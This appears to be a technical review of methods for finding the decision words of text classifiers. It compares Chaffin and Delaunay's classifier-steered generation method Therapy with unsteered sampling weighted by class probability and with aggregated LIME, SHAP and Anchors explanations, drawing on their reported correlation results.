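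The program writes 3,000 texts for each class. At 50 simulations per token, a text of 100 tokens takes about 5,000 runs of the classifier, so each class takes about 15 million. That is practical for a logistic regression, but it could require too much computation for a large neural network and be expensive with an online service that charges per query. The researchers published their generated texts along with their code so that others would not have to generate them again.

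Next, the program pools the texts from all classes, computes tf-idf values over the whole collection and fits a logistic regression to distinguish the classes. The weights of this surrogate model are the explanation. Therapy trains its surrogate on new texts and their class labels, while LIME uses altered copies of one text and their class probabilities. Therapy's surrogate therefore treats a text to which the classifier assigns a class probability of 0.99 the same as one at 0.70. The surrogate could also use short phrases such as "not good", but the researchers kept to single words because the available LIME and SHAP code could not handle phrases.

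Therapy was tested on two glass-box classifiers, both logistic regressions. One labels Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. The other sorts articles from AG News, a public dataset of online news, into world, sports, business and science/technology.

### Why the remaining words should come from the classifier

Words that are frequent in the steered texts are likely to be important to the classifier. "The" is an exception, since it is frequent in almost anything a language model writes. Chaffin and Delaunay answer that p(x) is the same for every class. A word that is frequent only because of p(x) should therefore be frequent in the texts of every class, so analyzing all classes together should filter it out. In the French version, they explicitly conclude that the remaining terms are due to the classifier's part of the distribution. The English version includes the claim about filtering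 but omits this conclusion.

For whole texts, simple algebra supports the argument. Dividing the class-conditional distribution for class c by the one for class c′ gives

p(x|c) / p(x|c′) = [D(c|x) / D(c′|x)] · [Z_c′ / Z_c]

The language model's probability cancels out, and the last factor is the same for every text. A logistic regression trained on equal numbers of texts from two classes estimates a ratio of this kind. If the steered texts were true samples and the surrogate were flexible enough, the surrogate would recover the classifier's odds, up to a constant factor. However, Therapy draws conclusions about single words, and the cancellation may not carry over to them.

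Suppose the program has written 3,000 positive and 3,000 negative reviews. "People" occurs in 900 of each, while "great" occurs in 1,200 positive reviews and 150 negative ones. The logistic regression should filter out "people" by giving it a weight near zero, since it is equally common in both classes, and give "great" a large positive weight.

The logistic regression must do most of this filtering, although Chaffin and Delaunay credit tf-idf with it. Tf-idf weights a word only by how many texts contain it, regardless of their class. By the formula given earlier, its factor is 2.2 for "people" and 2.5 for "great", a small difference for two words that the method is supposed to treat in opposite ways.

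### Reasons for steering

The most practical advantage of steering over LIME and SHAP is that it needs no input texts. It also searches more widely. Chaffin and Delaunay compare Therapy to a variant of LIME in which a language model fills the gaps left by deleted words. If the variant replaces two words of a review, the result stays close to the original. The more words it replaces, the less the original influences the result, and in the extreme case the language model writes the whole text, as it does in Therapy. Therapy can therefore find words that occur in none of the investigator's texts, which is useful if the classifier has a bias too subtle to show up in the available data. But the search is still limited by the subjects and vocabulary that the language model tends to use.

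The researchers also argue for using the classifier during writing instead of afterwards. An unsteered language model may not produce the words that matter to the classifier, and it also produces texts that fall between classes. For instance, an article about a phone company's share price contains words typical of both business and technology, so whichever label it gets, it lends some weight to words of the other class. Steering toward a high class probability should reduce both the number of such texts and the number of rare words that the classifier ignores. A comparison with unsteered texts can test these claims about efficiency and clarity.

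Finally, the classifier itself steers the text. Chaffin and Delaunay contrast this with Polyjuice and GYC, two earlier tools that rewrite a given text according to a code, such as one for changing its sentiment. These tools rely on what their language model has learned about sentiment, which may differ from what the classifier has learned. For example, a classifier that mistakenly treats "Posting" as a sign of atheism can push Therapy's search toward that word, while a language model simply asked for atheist writing would not be steered toward it.

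### Choosing the highest-scored token

Therapy selects the token with the highest average score, whereas PPL-MCTS selects the most visited one. Suppose that after 50 simulations "good" has 30 visits and an average score of 0.80, while "superb" has 5 visits and an average of 0.92. Therapy would select "superb" and PPL-MCTS would select "good". The number of visits depends partly on the language model's probability for a token, so the most visited token tends to be closer to what the language model would have written by itself. Chaffin and Delaunay use the highest score because they want texts that are as stereotypical of the class as possible.

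An average over five simulations is less reliable than one over 30, so "superb" may lead because of one favourable continuation. The choice also deliberately exaggerates the class. Exaggeration might still be a good way to find decision words, provided that it adds words that influence the classifier and not just words that tend to appear alongside them.

The researchers compared the two rules by Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the order is identical, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. For each class, they took the words with a true weight above 1 in the glass-box classifier and compared their true ranking with the ranking by Therapy's weights:

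| Class | Most visited token | Highest-scored token |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, positive | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Amazon, negative | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| AG News, world | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| AG News, sports | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| AG News, business | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| AG News, science/technology | 0.22 | 0.30 |

Writing the highest-scored token was better for all four news topics and made almost no difference for reviews. Chaffin and Delaunay suggest that a language model seldom mixes positive and negative words in the same text, so reviews separate well without much steering, while news topics overlap more. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because the p-values they report test whether each correlation differs from zero, not whether the two rules differ. The consistent advantage across the news topics is more convincing than any single difference.

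### How many texts are enough

More texts cover more words but take more computation, so Chaffin and Delaunay measured how the correlation with the glass-box weights changed as the number of texts per class grew. It rose quickly and then levelled off. They conclude that a small number of texts gives a good overview of the classifier, and they used 3,000 per class in their other experiments.

However, the correlation levels off well below 1, and is between 0.27 and 0.49 at 3,000 texts per class. Random variation shrinks with more texts, so most of the remaining disagreement probably has other causes. OPT-125m may rarely write some of the decision words, and some words may get large weights even though the classifier barely uses them. Generating another 3,000 texts in the same way would not correct such errors.

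In practice, an investigator doesn't know the true weights, so they can't draw this curve. They could instead add texts until the list of top words stops changing, but a stable list can still contain the wrong words.

### What the output looks like

The two sample texts that Chaffin and Delaunay print for each class show what the classifier accepts as an example of that class and how far the language model's text is from the classifier's subject. Neither of the positive "reviews" reads like a product review. One is about a game ("I'm so happy with the game"), and the other congratulates someone on an online forum ("what a great job you've put in"). OPT-125m evidently learned from many forum posts, and a sample for the business class also mentions a "subreddit", a section of the discussion site Reddit.

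The negative samples are closer to the subject. One calls something "the most boring thing ever", and the other complains about a faulty app or phone and a refund. One world news sample confusedly describes a Gulf airport as a city with more than two billion inhabitants, and the other is a story about American military intelligence spying on allies. False statements like the one about the airport don't harm the method, because it uses only the words.

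The top words for each class are a mixture. The table below sorts some of them by eye, so it shows what looks plausible to a human reader, not what the glass-box classifiers use.

| Class | Look like decision words | Look like habits of the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | great, love, good, awesome, easy, fun, nice | ve, years, people, lot, things, heard |
| Negative | bad, problem, wrong, money | idea, guess, thing, fact, thought |
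| World | killed, president, military, police, country | agree, wrong, sex, working, days |
| Sports | game, season, team, won, title | guy, didn, time, wasn |
| Business | price, trade, pay, deal, store | care, things, kind, happened |
| Science/technology | computer, internet, phone, online, pc | ve, ll, lot, understand, idea |

The program splits words at apostrophes, so "I've" and "you've" produce the fragment "ve", and "didn't" produces "didn". The forum text in the positive class suggests that "ve" may be on the list because OPT-125m tends to write thank-you messages containing "you've" when the search pushes it toward words like "great".

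The same explanation could apply to "people", which is among the top words for positive reviews, world news and science/technology. A word that is more common in two of the four news topics than in the others still helps the logistic regression tell those two from the rest. "People" can therefore appear under two topics even though, by the filtering argument, words common to several classes should drop out.

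Other entries are harder to judge because a word that looks odd may still be one the classifier uses, as with "också" in the Swedish speeches. The negative list includes "don", "doesn", "didn" and "isn". Unhappy customers write "doesn't work" and "don't buy", so a classifier trained on reviews may well have learned to use these fragments. "Work" is on the negative list and "works" is on the positive one, which fits this reading. "Sex" looks out of place under world news, but a classifier could have learned it from reports about abuse trials.

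"Boring" and "refund" occur in the negative samples but are not among the top 20 negative words, which include "thing" and "guess". Software for logistic regression usually penalises large weights, so a word gets a large weight only if it improves the predictions for many texts. If the penalty applies here, it favours words that are moderately useful in thousands of texts over words that are decisive in a few dozen.

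Anyone could settle such doubts in this experiment by looking up the words' weights, because the classifiers are published glass-box models. Chaffin and Delaunay report correlations over whole lists, not the true weights of individual entries such as "people" or "ve".

### The older idea behind the method

Researchers were generating inputs to find out what a neural network responds to long before Therapy. The technique is called activation maximisation, and Mishra, Stoller and colleagues (2019), in *GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks*, trace it to work by Erhan and colleagues in 2009. A program starts from random noise and changes it step by step to raise the output f of a chosen part of the network:

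x̂ = argmax f(x)

If f is an image classifier's output for "dog", the result should show which features the classifier associates with dogs. But the program often finds an input that gets an extreme output and looks nothing like the images the classifier is used on. Such an input is hard to interpret and reveals little about how the classifier behaves on real images.

The remedy is a prior, which is anything that keeps the search among realistic inputs. Early priors were hand-written rules. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues used a learned prior, a network trained to turn a classifier's internal features back into pictures. According to Mishra and colleagues, this made the images considerably easier to interpret. In 2017, Nguyen and colleagues added a network trained to clean up corrupted data, which kept those features realistic too. In Therapy, the language model serves as the learned prior.

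Mishra and colleagues themselves studied a classifier that detects singing in music. Their prior was the generator of a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other: the generator g produces examples from random numbers, and its opponent tries to distinguish them from real ones. They searched over the 128 random numbers z that go into the generator, not over the sound itself:

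ẑ = argmax [ f(g(z)) + λ log p(z) ]

The weight λ controls the balance between a high classifier output and realism. The exponent α does the same in PPL-MCTS, but Therapy sets α = 1, which removes the realism term from the score.

The music experiment shows what can go wrong if the balance is poor. Mishra and colleagues tried 27 combinations of λ and two search settings. The worst drove the classifier's output to extreme values with sparse sounds whose peak energy was about ten times that of real recordings. The best made only small changes to the generator's initial output.

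To rank the combinations, they compared the classifier's outputs for 50 generated excerpts with its outputs for the 50 highest-scoring real ones. Their measure adds the squared difference between the two averages to the squared difference between the two standard deviations. A good set of examples therefore has outputs about as high as those of the top real excerpts, but no higher, and they vary about as much. Therapy has no similar check against exaggeration, and this one requires real texts.

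Text also required a different kind of search, because "good" cannot be changed into "great" by tiny steps, the way a sound can be made slightly louder or a pixel slightly darker. PPL-MCTS therefore tries out tokens, whereas activation maximisation follows a gradient. This means Therapy needs only the classifier's outputs, not the access to its internals that activation maximisation requires. Therapy also reduces thousands of examples to word weights, while Mishra and colleagues inspect theirs directly.

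### Therapy in later work

In his doctoral thesis, *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, defended in Rennes in December 2023, Delaunay (2024) calls Therapy the first accurate method that depends on neither the type of model nor the data. But the thesis is about local explanations and mentions Therapy only in this short passage.

Two of its general points still apply to Therapy. Delaunay warns that a simple model such as logistic regression may not capture every variation in the output of a model with a vast number of parameters, and Therapy uses such a simple model as its last step. He also observes that researchers tend to develop increasingly complex explanation methods, although complexity does not make a model more transparent and sometimes makes it less so. Therapy adds a language model and a tree search to the classifier it is meant to explain, so anyone who finds "ve" on the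 resulting list has to work out whether it is there because of the classifier, the language model or the search.

Chaffin and Delaunay suggest an extension in which the last step runs LIME or SHAP on the steered texts instead of fitting a logistic regression to them. If "you've" only accompanies "great", deleting "you've" should have little effect on the classifier's output, so the word should get little weight. Steering would still supply the texts when no data is available.

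*GIFT*, a framework published in 2026, takes a similar approach to image classifiers. It generates altered versions of images that change a classifier's decision. A vision-language model describes the changes in words, and a large language model condenses the descriptions into hypotheses about the classifier's general rules. GIFT then tests each hypothesis by editing images and measuring whether the edits have the predicted effect. Therapy gives the investigator its word list without such a check, although the researchers replace words in one evaluation.

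## The case for sampling freely and labelling afterwards

An investigator could also skip the search and let the language model write without guidance. The classifier then classifies each finished text once, and the investigator looks at which words are associated with which class. Chaffin and Delaunay used this procedure as a baseline for Therapy, and Du and colleagues also generate sentences first and then filter them with the classifier.

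The main advantage of sampling freely is that the investigator knows exactly which distribution the texts come from. Unsteered texts are samples from p(x), so a word's frequency among them estimates its frequency under p(x). In texts from PPL-MCTS, a word's frequency also depends on the number of simulations, the exploration constant and the repetition penalty.

### Weighting texts by class probability

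The classifier can label each text, but its class probabilities can also serve as weights. After the language model has written N texts x₁, …, x_N, the estimated frequency of word w in class c is

f(w|c) = Σ D(c|xᵢ) over the texts that contain w / Σ D(c|xᵢ) over all N texts

This estimates the fraction of texts in the class-conditional distribution that contain the word. It is a case of importance sampling, which *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) describes for a general target of this form. If the texts come from some distribution q, each gets the weight [p(x)/q(x)] · D(c|x). When they come from the language model itself, q equals p and the weight is just the class probability D(c|x). The estimate converges to the true frequency as N grows.

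Here is the calculation for five invented reviews:

| Review | D(positive\|x) | Contains "great" | Contains "broke" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great phone, great price | 0.95 | yes | no |
| Great idea, but mine broke | 0.30 | yes | yes |
| The battery lasts for days | 0.65 | no | no |
| The screen broke in a week | 0.05 | no | yes |
| Arrived on Tuesday | 0.55 | no | no |

The positive-class probabilities add up to 2.5. The two reviews with "great" contribute 0.95 + 0.30 = 1.25, so the estimated frequency of "great" in the positive class is 1.25 / 2.5 = 0.50. For "broke" it is 0.35 / 2.5 = 0.14. Each review's weight for the negative class is one minus its positive-class probability, which gives estimated frequencies of 0.30 for "great" and 0.66 for "broke".

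Using labels instead would make "great" look like a negative word. The classifier labels the first, third and fifth reviews positive, so "great" occurs in one of three positive reviews and one of two negative ones. The lukewarm "Arrived on Tuesday" also counts as much as "Great phone, great price". A larger sample would probably correct the sign, but labels would still discard information. *Generate, Annotate, and Learn* (He, Nassar and colleagues, 2021) found a small advantage for class probabilities over labels when training new classifiers on generated text. Scores rose from 95.0 to 95.3 on the sentiment of film reviews and from 63.0 to 65.1 on judging whether sentences are grammatical.

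The estimate also makes it easy to correct for how often the language model uses a word. "Great" occurs in 40% of the five reviews and has an estimated frequency of 50% in the positive class, a ratio of 1.25. This ratio always equals the average class probability of the texts with the word (here 0.625) divided by the average for all texts (0.50), so a ratio above 1 shows only that the word is associated with the class. A fragment like "ve" may be common in the language model's writing, but its ratio stays near 1 unless the texts that contain it get higher class probabilities than average.

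One sample works for every class, since only the weights change from class to class. It also works for every classifier, so an investigator comparing two versions of a spam filter can run both on the same texts. Therapy would need a separate search for each version.

### Why the label should come last

He et al. also make a theoretical case for labelling afterwards. If a generator writes texts for given classes and those classes serve as the labels, an ideal learner reproduces the class probabilities that Bayes' rule derives from the generator. This is a problem if those probabilities are worse than the classifier's.

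Their experiment supports this. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write texts for a requested class and used them as extra training data. Using the requested classes as labels lowered the grammar score from 63.6 to 58.4 and the film-review score from 94.8 to 92.9. When a classifier relabelled the same kind of texts, the scores were 65.2 and 95.4. Texts written without a requested class did about equally well, at 65.1 and 95.3.

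So the class-specific texts were usable, but their labels were not. This is weaker evidence against Therapy, because Therapy steers with the classifier under study, so its texts should mostly belong to the intended class. Running the classifier again on every steered text would check this and take little compute.

### How the baseline compared with Therapy

Chaffin and Delaunay fitted the same kind of logistic regression to unsteered texts, with the glass-box classifier's labels, and compared its weights with the true ones. These are the Spearman correlations, next to those for both versions of the search:

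| Class | Unsteered | Steered, most visited token | Steered, highest-scored token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, positive | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Amazon, negative | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| AG News, world | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| AG News, sports | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| AG News, business | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| AG News, science/technology | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

Therapy's search did not raise the correlation on the Amazon reviews. On the news topics, it raised the correlation by between 0.02 and 0.05 for three of the four, and by 0.18 for science/technology. The reported p-values imply that each topic's correlation was computed over somewhat more than 300 words, which gives it a standard error of about 0.05. Only the science/technology gain is clearly larger than that.

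Steering with the most visited token did worse than no steering on world, sports and business. Its average over the four topics was 0.26, the same as the baseline's. So the benefit on news seems to come from combining the search with the highest-score rule, not from classifier guidance alone.

Chaffin and Delaunay's explanation is that news topics overlap more than positive and negative reviews do. This fits the difference between the datasets, but it doesn't explain why one topic accounts for most of the gain. Another possible explanation is that OPT-125m writes a lot of forum chat, which the news classifier must assign to one of its four classes. If much of it is labelled science/technology, the baseline's word list for that class would fill up with chat vocabulary. Weighting texts by class probability might help, since a text with a probability of 0.4 would count as 0.4 instead of 1, but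 the baseline used only labels.

Two other tests favoured Therapy somewhat more. The first measured how many of the listed words were among the classifier's true top words, and how many of those top words the list included. On this test, the baseline was competitive on Amazon and clearly worse on AG News. In the second, the word-replacement test, Therapy did better than the baseline on both datasets, especially AG News.

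### Cost

These comparisons don't account for compute. At the settings Chaffin and colleagues used for Amazon reviews, the search runs the classifier about 4,900 times per text (50 iterations for each of 98 tokens), while an unsteered text needs only one run.

The two methods differ less in how much they use the language model. Each iteration of the search also needs a set of next-token probabilities for the node it expands, so a steered text takes about 4,900 language-model steps and an unsteered one takes 98. Sampling 50 unsteered texts and keeping the best therefore takes about as much language-model time as steering one text, and it was slightly more accurate than the search on these reviews.

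These figures give two rough break-even points. If the classifier costs much more to run than the language model, unsteered sampling supplies more texts of a class for the same money when at least one in 4,900 unsteered texts belongs to that class. If the language model costs much more, the class must make up at least 2% of unsteered texts. Positive and negative reviews are probably well above both thresholds. For such classes, a fair comparison would give the baseline many more texts than Therapy, although the extra texts may not help much once the correlation has levelled off.

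### When the class is rare

The case for steering is strongest when the language model rarely writes texts of the class. Suppose a classifier picks out radiology reports that mention a fracture, and only one unsteered text in 10,000 falls in that class. Collecting 3,000 examples without steering then takes about 30 million draws. At 98 tokens each, those draws take 2.9 billion language-model steps. That is 200 times as many steps as producing 3,000 steered texts takes, and the draws also require twice as many classifier runs.

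The search might still fail, because in the PUCT formula the difference between scores of 0.0001 and 0.001 is tiny compared with the exploration bonus. Until the search finds a text with a substantial class probability, it mostly follows the language model's preferences. Chaffin and Delaunay do not report how often unsteered texts fell in each class, so we can't tell from their results at what point steering starts to help.

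Weighting does not get around the shortage of examples. With unequal weights, the number of texts overstates how much information a sample contains, and statisticians use the *effective sample size* instead. This is the number of texts drawn directly from the class-conditional distribution that would give an equally precise estimate. The usual formula is

N_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

with wᵢ = D(c|xᵢ) for unsteered texts. If all weights are equal, N_eff equals N, and if one text has all the weight, N_eff is 1. For the five reviews and the positive class it is 2.5² / 1.72, or about 3.6.

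If one of 10,000 unsteered texts has a class probability of 0.9 and the others each have 0.0001, the effective sample size is about 4.5. The 9,999 irrelevant texts hold more than half of the total weight, because their probabilities add up to about 1.0, so the estimated word frequencies would mainly describe ordinary text. An investigator could avoid this by counting only texts above some threshold, such as 0.5, but would then have only one example.

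*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) cites a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that the number of samples needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and the distribution that supplies the samples. This growth is less of a problem here because no class probability exceeds 1, so the divergence is at most log(1/Z), where Z is the average class probability of unsteered texts. Its exponential is therefore at most 1/Z, or 10,000 if Z is 0.0001.

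### What the effective sample size misses

Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) estimate in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that thousands of publications use this measure, and argue that the usual formula approximates it poorly. Two of their objections matter for word lists.

The formula uses only the weights. If none of 10,000 sampled texts belongs to the class and every text gets a class probability of 0.0001, all the weights are equal and the formula gives 10,000, a perfect result. An investigator should therefore also check the highest class probabilities in the sample.

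The effective sample size also does not depend on what the investigator wants to estimate. Elvira and colleagues give an example in which the samples come from the target itself, so the effective sample size is as high as it can be, yet the relative error for a rare event grows without limit as the event becomes rarer. A decision word can be so rare that it occurs in only one text per 1,000. It would then turn up in about three of 3,000 samples from the target, and chance could easily make that one or five.

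The standard derivation, as given in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), assumes that the squared error of the quantity being estimated is unrelated to the weights. This is doubtful for the words the investigator most wants to find, because a decision word changes the class probability, which is the weight.

Elvira and colleagues suggest including the quantity of interest in the formula. For word frequencies, this means using only the weights of texts that contain the word. For "great" in the five reviews, the formula then gives 1.25² / (0.95² + 0.30²), or about 1.6. An investigator could compute this figure for every word on a list and drop words whose frequency estimates depend on too few texts.

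### Making the class less rare

Several methods between free sampling and a full search yield more texts of the class, and the simplest is a topical prompt. If the prompt "The X-ray of the patient's wrist showed" raises the fracture class from one text in 10,000 to one in 20, then 3,000 examples take 60,000 draws. The texts still come from a known distribution, the language model's distribution given that prompt. The results apply only to texts that begin this way, so it makes sense to use several prompts, leave the prompts' words out of the count, and compare classes within the same prompt.

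The prompt should name a topic, not the class. *Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2024) reports that a model asked to write an example of a given class may leak the label through its choice of words. For example, when asked for yes/no questions whose answer was "false", the model used words such as "only" that hinted at the answer. A word list built from such texts could include "only" because of the request, even if the classifier ignores that word.

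Another option is to sample from a language model fine-tuned on the right domain. He and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on each task's texts with the labels removed. This requires texts from the domain, but not necessarily the classifier's own training data. A small GPT-2 was enough for some tasks. On film reviews, it gave a final score of 95.5, compared with 95.3 for the large version. He and colleagues drew each token only from the model's top candidates, which, as with FUDGE, could exclude rare decision words.

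An investigator can also sample from an altered language model and correct for the alteration by weighting each text x by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to estimate how often chat models give harmful answers, and could measure probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples. The correction requires q(x), which PPL-MCTS does not provide. As Xefteri and colleagues point out, the correction also can't recover a text that the altered model would never write.

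## The case for starting from real texts

A classifier in use processes one kind of text, such as a shop's reviews or a newspaper's articles. On the view that explanations should start from real texts, a decision word is worth finding only if it affects decisions on that kind of text. Forum slang may strongly affect the news classifier's output, but that hardly matters to a newspaper that classifies only its own articles.

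Real texts also contain things that a language model seldom writes. The word "Posting" came from the headers of newsgroup messages, where it was so common that anyone who explained the classifier's decisions on a few dozen real messages would almost certainly find it. A language model that writes only the body of a message might never produce it. The investigator does not need the training data to find such a word, since other messages from the same newsgroups have similar headers.

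LIME and SHAP explain one prediction at a time, so an investigator who wants a list of decision words has to choose some texts and combine their explanations.

### Combining local explanations

Ribeiro and his co-authors proposed a procedure called submodular pick alongside LIME. It presents a small number of texts with their explanations, chosen to cover as many important words as possible. Each word j first gets a global importance

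I_j = √(Σᵢ W_ij)

where W_ij is the size of its LIME coefficient in text i. The program then selects texts one by one, each time taking the text whose explanation adds the most importance from new words. *L2GTX* applies a similar idea to classifiers of time series: *L2GTX* (2026) merges local explanations into a summary for each class and limits the number of example series.

The formula favours common words. Suppose LIME gives "refund" a coefficient of 0.36 in a single review and "the" a coefficient of 0.01 in each of 144 reviews. Their global importances are √0.36 = 0.6 and √1.44 = 1.2, so submodular pick would choose a review that adds only "the" over one that adds only "refund". Saynova and colleagues had this problem with their neural classifier of Swedish speeches. In the first speech that submodular pick selected, eight of the ten listed words were words like "is", "the" and "we".

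Their own ranking by average importance per occurrence moves such words to the bottom of the list. But "budgetpropositionen" (the budget bill) came out as important for both parties, probably because the parties mention it in different contexts. A combined list of single words loses that context, although context is one reason for starting from real texts.

Averaging also favours rare words. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, studied this trade-off using Anchors. A word in a text is an anchor if the classifier nearly always keeps its label when a program replaces other words at random with plausible alternatives. For each word, the researchers count how often it is an anchor (A⁺) and how often it occurs without being one (A⁻). They then compute a score that treats some of the anchors as false alarms. If half of them are, the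 score is

2 · A⁺ / ΣA⁺ − A⁻ / ΣA⁻

where the sums run over all words. Here are three invented words from a collection with 1,000 anchors and 50,000 other occurrences:

| Word | A⁺ | A⁻ | √A⁺ | A⁺ / (A⁺ + A⁻) | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 5,940 | 7.7 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| broke | 40 | 10 | 6.3 | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| narrower | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

The square root ranks "the" first, the average ranks "narrower" first, and the corrected score ranks "broke" first. The real lists show much the same pattern. For a neural classifier that detects spam among toy reviews, the top words for the non-spam class included "not", "it" and "the" under the square root, "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths" under the average, and "not", "disappointment" and "broke" under the corrected score.

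Mor and colleagues tested the lists by deleting the top words from the texts and measuring how far the class probability fell. The average did worst, and the square root did about as well as the corrected score. They prefer the corrected score because they find its lists more useful. That is reasonable for lists that people will read, but the test gives little reason to think that the common words on the square root's list are mistakes.

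The corrected score also did better than a baseline that ignores local explanations and ranks each word by the share of texts containing it that the classifier assigns to the class. This is some evidence that measuring a word's influence works better than counting its associations, but the comparison isn't clean because the baseline gives the highest possible score to any word that occurs in only one text of the class.

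Mor and colleagues gathered more direct evidence by writing short sentences around top words and appending these sentences to every text of the opposite class. Adding "It is just a small item" lowered the spam classifier's accuracy by 60%. With "usual" in place of "small", the drop was 8%. The researchers chose the sentences by hand, but such a large difference from changing one word is hard to explain unless the word influences the classifier.

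Combining local explanations takes a lot of computation, because the program has to test every word of every text. Mor and colleagues' first run on 10,000 texts took almost two days, and optimising the code reduced this to a little over an hour. Further shortcuts made the computation up to 30 times faster. For instance, the program tests each word less strictly, since errors partly cancel out over many texts, and skips words that can no longer reach the top 20. The fast and slow versions generally shared about 80% of their top words.

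A single list per class may still be too coarse. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) applies Mor and colleagues' aggregation to classifiers that detect machine-written dialogue. It compares one list per class with separate lists for each dialogue act (what an utterance does, such as asking a question or thanking someone). Deleting the words on the separate lists changed the predictions more than deleting those on the single list, in every combination of dataset, class and scoring method.

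The more recent *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche, 2026) defines a global explanation directly, without using local ones, as a small set K of features that largely fixes the label. The measure is how often the classifier gives the same label to a random input and a second random input that agrees with it on K. The best K depends on the distribution of inputs, so one classifier could have different explanations for news articles and forum posts. Koriche's algorithm has a mathematical guarantee, but only for features that vary independently, which words in a sentence do not.

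### LIME, SHAP and Therapy on the same classifiers

Chaffin and Delaunay compared Therapy with LIME and SHAP on their two logistic-regression glass boxes. They gave LIME and SHAP 500 texts from the test set of each dataset. For LIME, they kept the 35 most important words of each text and merged them into a list of 4,592 words for Amazon and 5,770 for AG News. For SHAP, they kept the 10,000 most important words per dataset. In a second condition, labeled "-other", they swapped the datasets, so LIME and SHAP explained the news classifier using product reviews and the review classifier using news articles.

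These are the Spearman correlations with the true weights:

| Class | SHAP | LIME | Therapy | SHAP-other | LIME-other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, positive | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Amazon, negative | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| AG News, world | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.27 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| AG News, sports | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| AG News, business | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
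| AG News, science/technology | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

When LIME and SHAP used texts from the right dataset, SHAP had the highest correlation for every class. Therapy did worse than LIME on the reviews and better on the news. Chaffin and Delaunay consider this a good result for Therapy because the other two methods had texts that were sure to contain the relevant words.

The correlations are less comparable than they appear in the table. Judging from the reported p-values, those for LIME and SHAP cover about 50 words per class, while Therapy's cover between about 110 and 370. A correlation over 50 words has a standard error of around 0.14. Therapy leads LIME by between 0.11 and 0.21 on each of the four news topics. Any one of these leads could easily be due to chance, but a lead on all four is less likely to be. Chaffin and Delaunay also don't explain how they combined LIME's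 weights for a word that occurred in several texts, a choice that made a large difference in Mor and colleagues' experiments.

The second test ignored ranking. For lists of 10 to 1,500 words, it measured precision, the share of listed words that are true top words, and recall, the share of true top words that are listed. LIME and SHAP did better than Therapy on both datasets, except that Therapy had higher recall than LIME on AG News. So LIME's AG News lists contained many of the right words, even though LIME ranked them poorly. Poor ranking is a minor problem for an investigator who plans to test each candidate word anyway.

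The third was the word-replacement test, run on 1,000 texts. For each text, the program went through a method's top 250 words for the text's class in order, replacing any that appeared in the text, until the label changed. Therapy changed about as many labels as LIME and SHAP on the Amazon reviews but clearly fewer on AG News.

This test can count a word as influential when it isn't, because the inserted word may be what flips the label. In the film-review classifier, a review whose only weighted word is a single "great" scores 2.0. Replacing "people" and "things" with "boring" lowers the score to −1.0, which makes the review negative, although "people" and "things" have weights of zero. Therapy's list for positive reviews includes both words. Chaffin and Delaunay noticed that methods based on generated text made more replacements, which they suggest is because these methods look for words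 that matter across the whole domain. Having ordinary words like "people" on the lists would also explain it.

SHAP's lead is the best evidence in this study for starting from real texts, and SHAP probably needed fewer runs of the classifier than Therapy. LIME's 500 explanations take about 2.5 million runs at its default settings, compared with about 15 million per class for Therapy, and SHAP, like LIME, can work from a sample of altered copies of each text.

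However, SHAP and Therapy differ both in the texts they use and in how they score words. Chaffin and Delaunay did not try SHAP on generated texts or Therapy's logistic regression on real ones, so SHAP's advantage might come from how it scores words. The linear glass box may also favour some methods over others.

### Texts from the wrong dataset

In the "-other" condition, Therapy had a higher correlation than LIME and SHAP for all six classes, though it beat LIME by only 0.01 on science/technology. It also had better precision and recall, and did better in the word-replacement test. With the wrong texts, the recall of LIME and SHAP stopped rising as the lists grew, because neither method can list a word that never occurs in its input. For example, "touchdown" might be a strong decision word for the sports class, but 500 product reviews are unlikely to include it.

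Replacing news articles with product reviews lowered SHAP's average correlation on the news topics from 0.56 to 0.07, but LIME's only from 0.16 to 0.15. On the sports and science/technology topics, LIME did better with the reviews. Chaffin and Delaunay describe the performance of both methods as collapsing without suitable texts, but this is true only of SHAP. LIME's low correlations on AG News must have a cause other than the choice of texts.

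The condition is meant to represent missing data, but few auditors would use product reviews to explain a news classifier. Someone without access to AG News could collect articles from newspaper websites, and someone without Amazon's reviews could use another shop's. The newspaper articles would contain "game", "president" and "shares", even if their style and subjects differed somewhat from the original data. Chaffin and Delaunay did not test similar text from another source, which is probably the most common case in practice.

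The extreme case is more realistic for confidential documents such as medical records, where an auditor may have nothing similar. A general language model would also be at a disadvantage there. OPT-125m's broad training data included news and online discussion, so the model was better suited to these two classifiers than it would be to one that sorts radiology reports.

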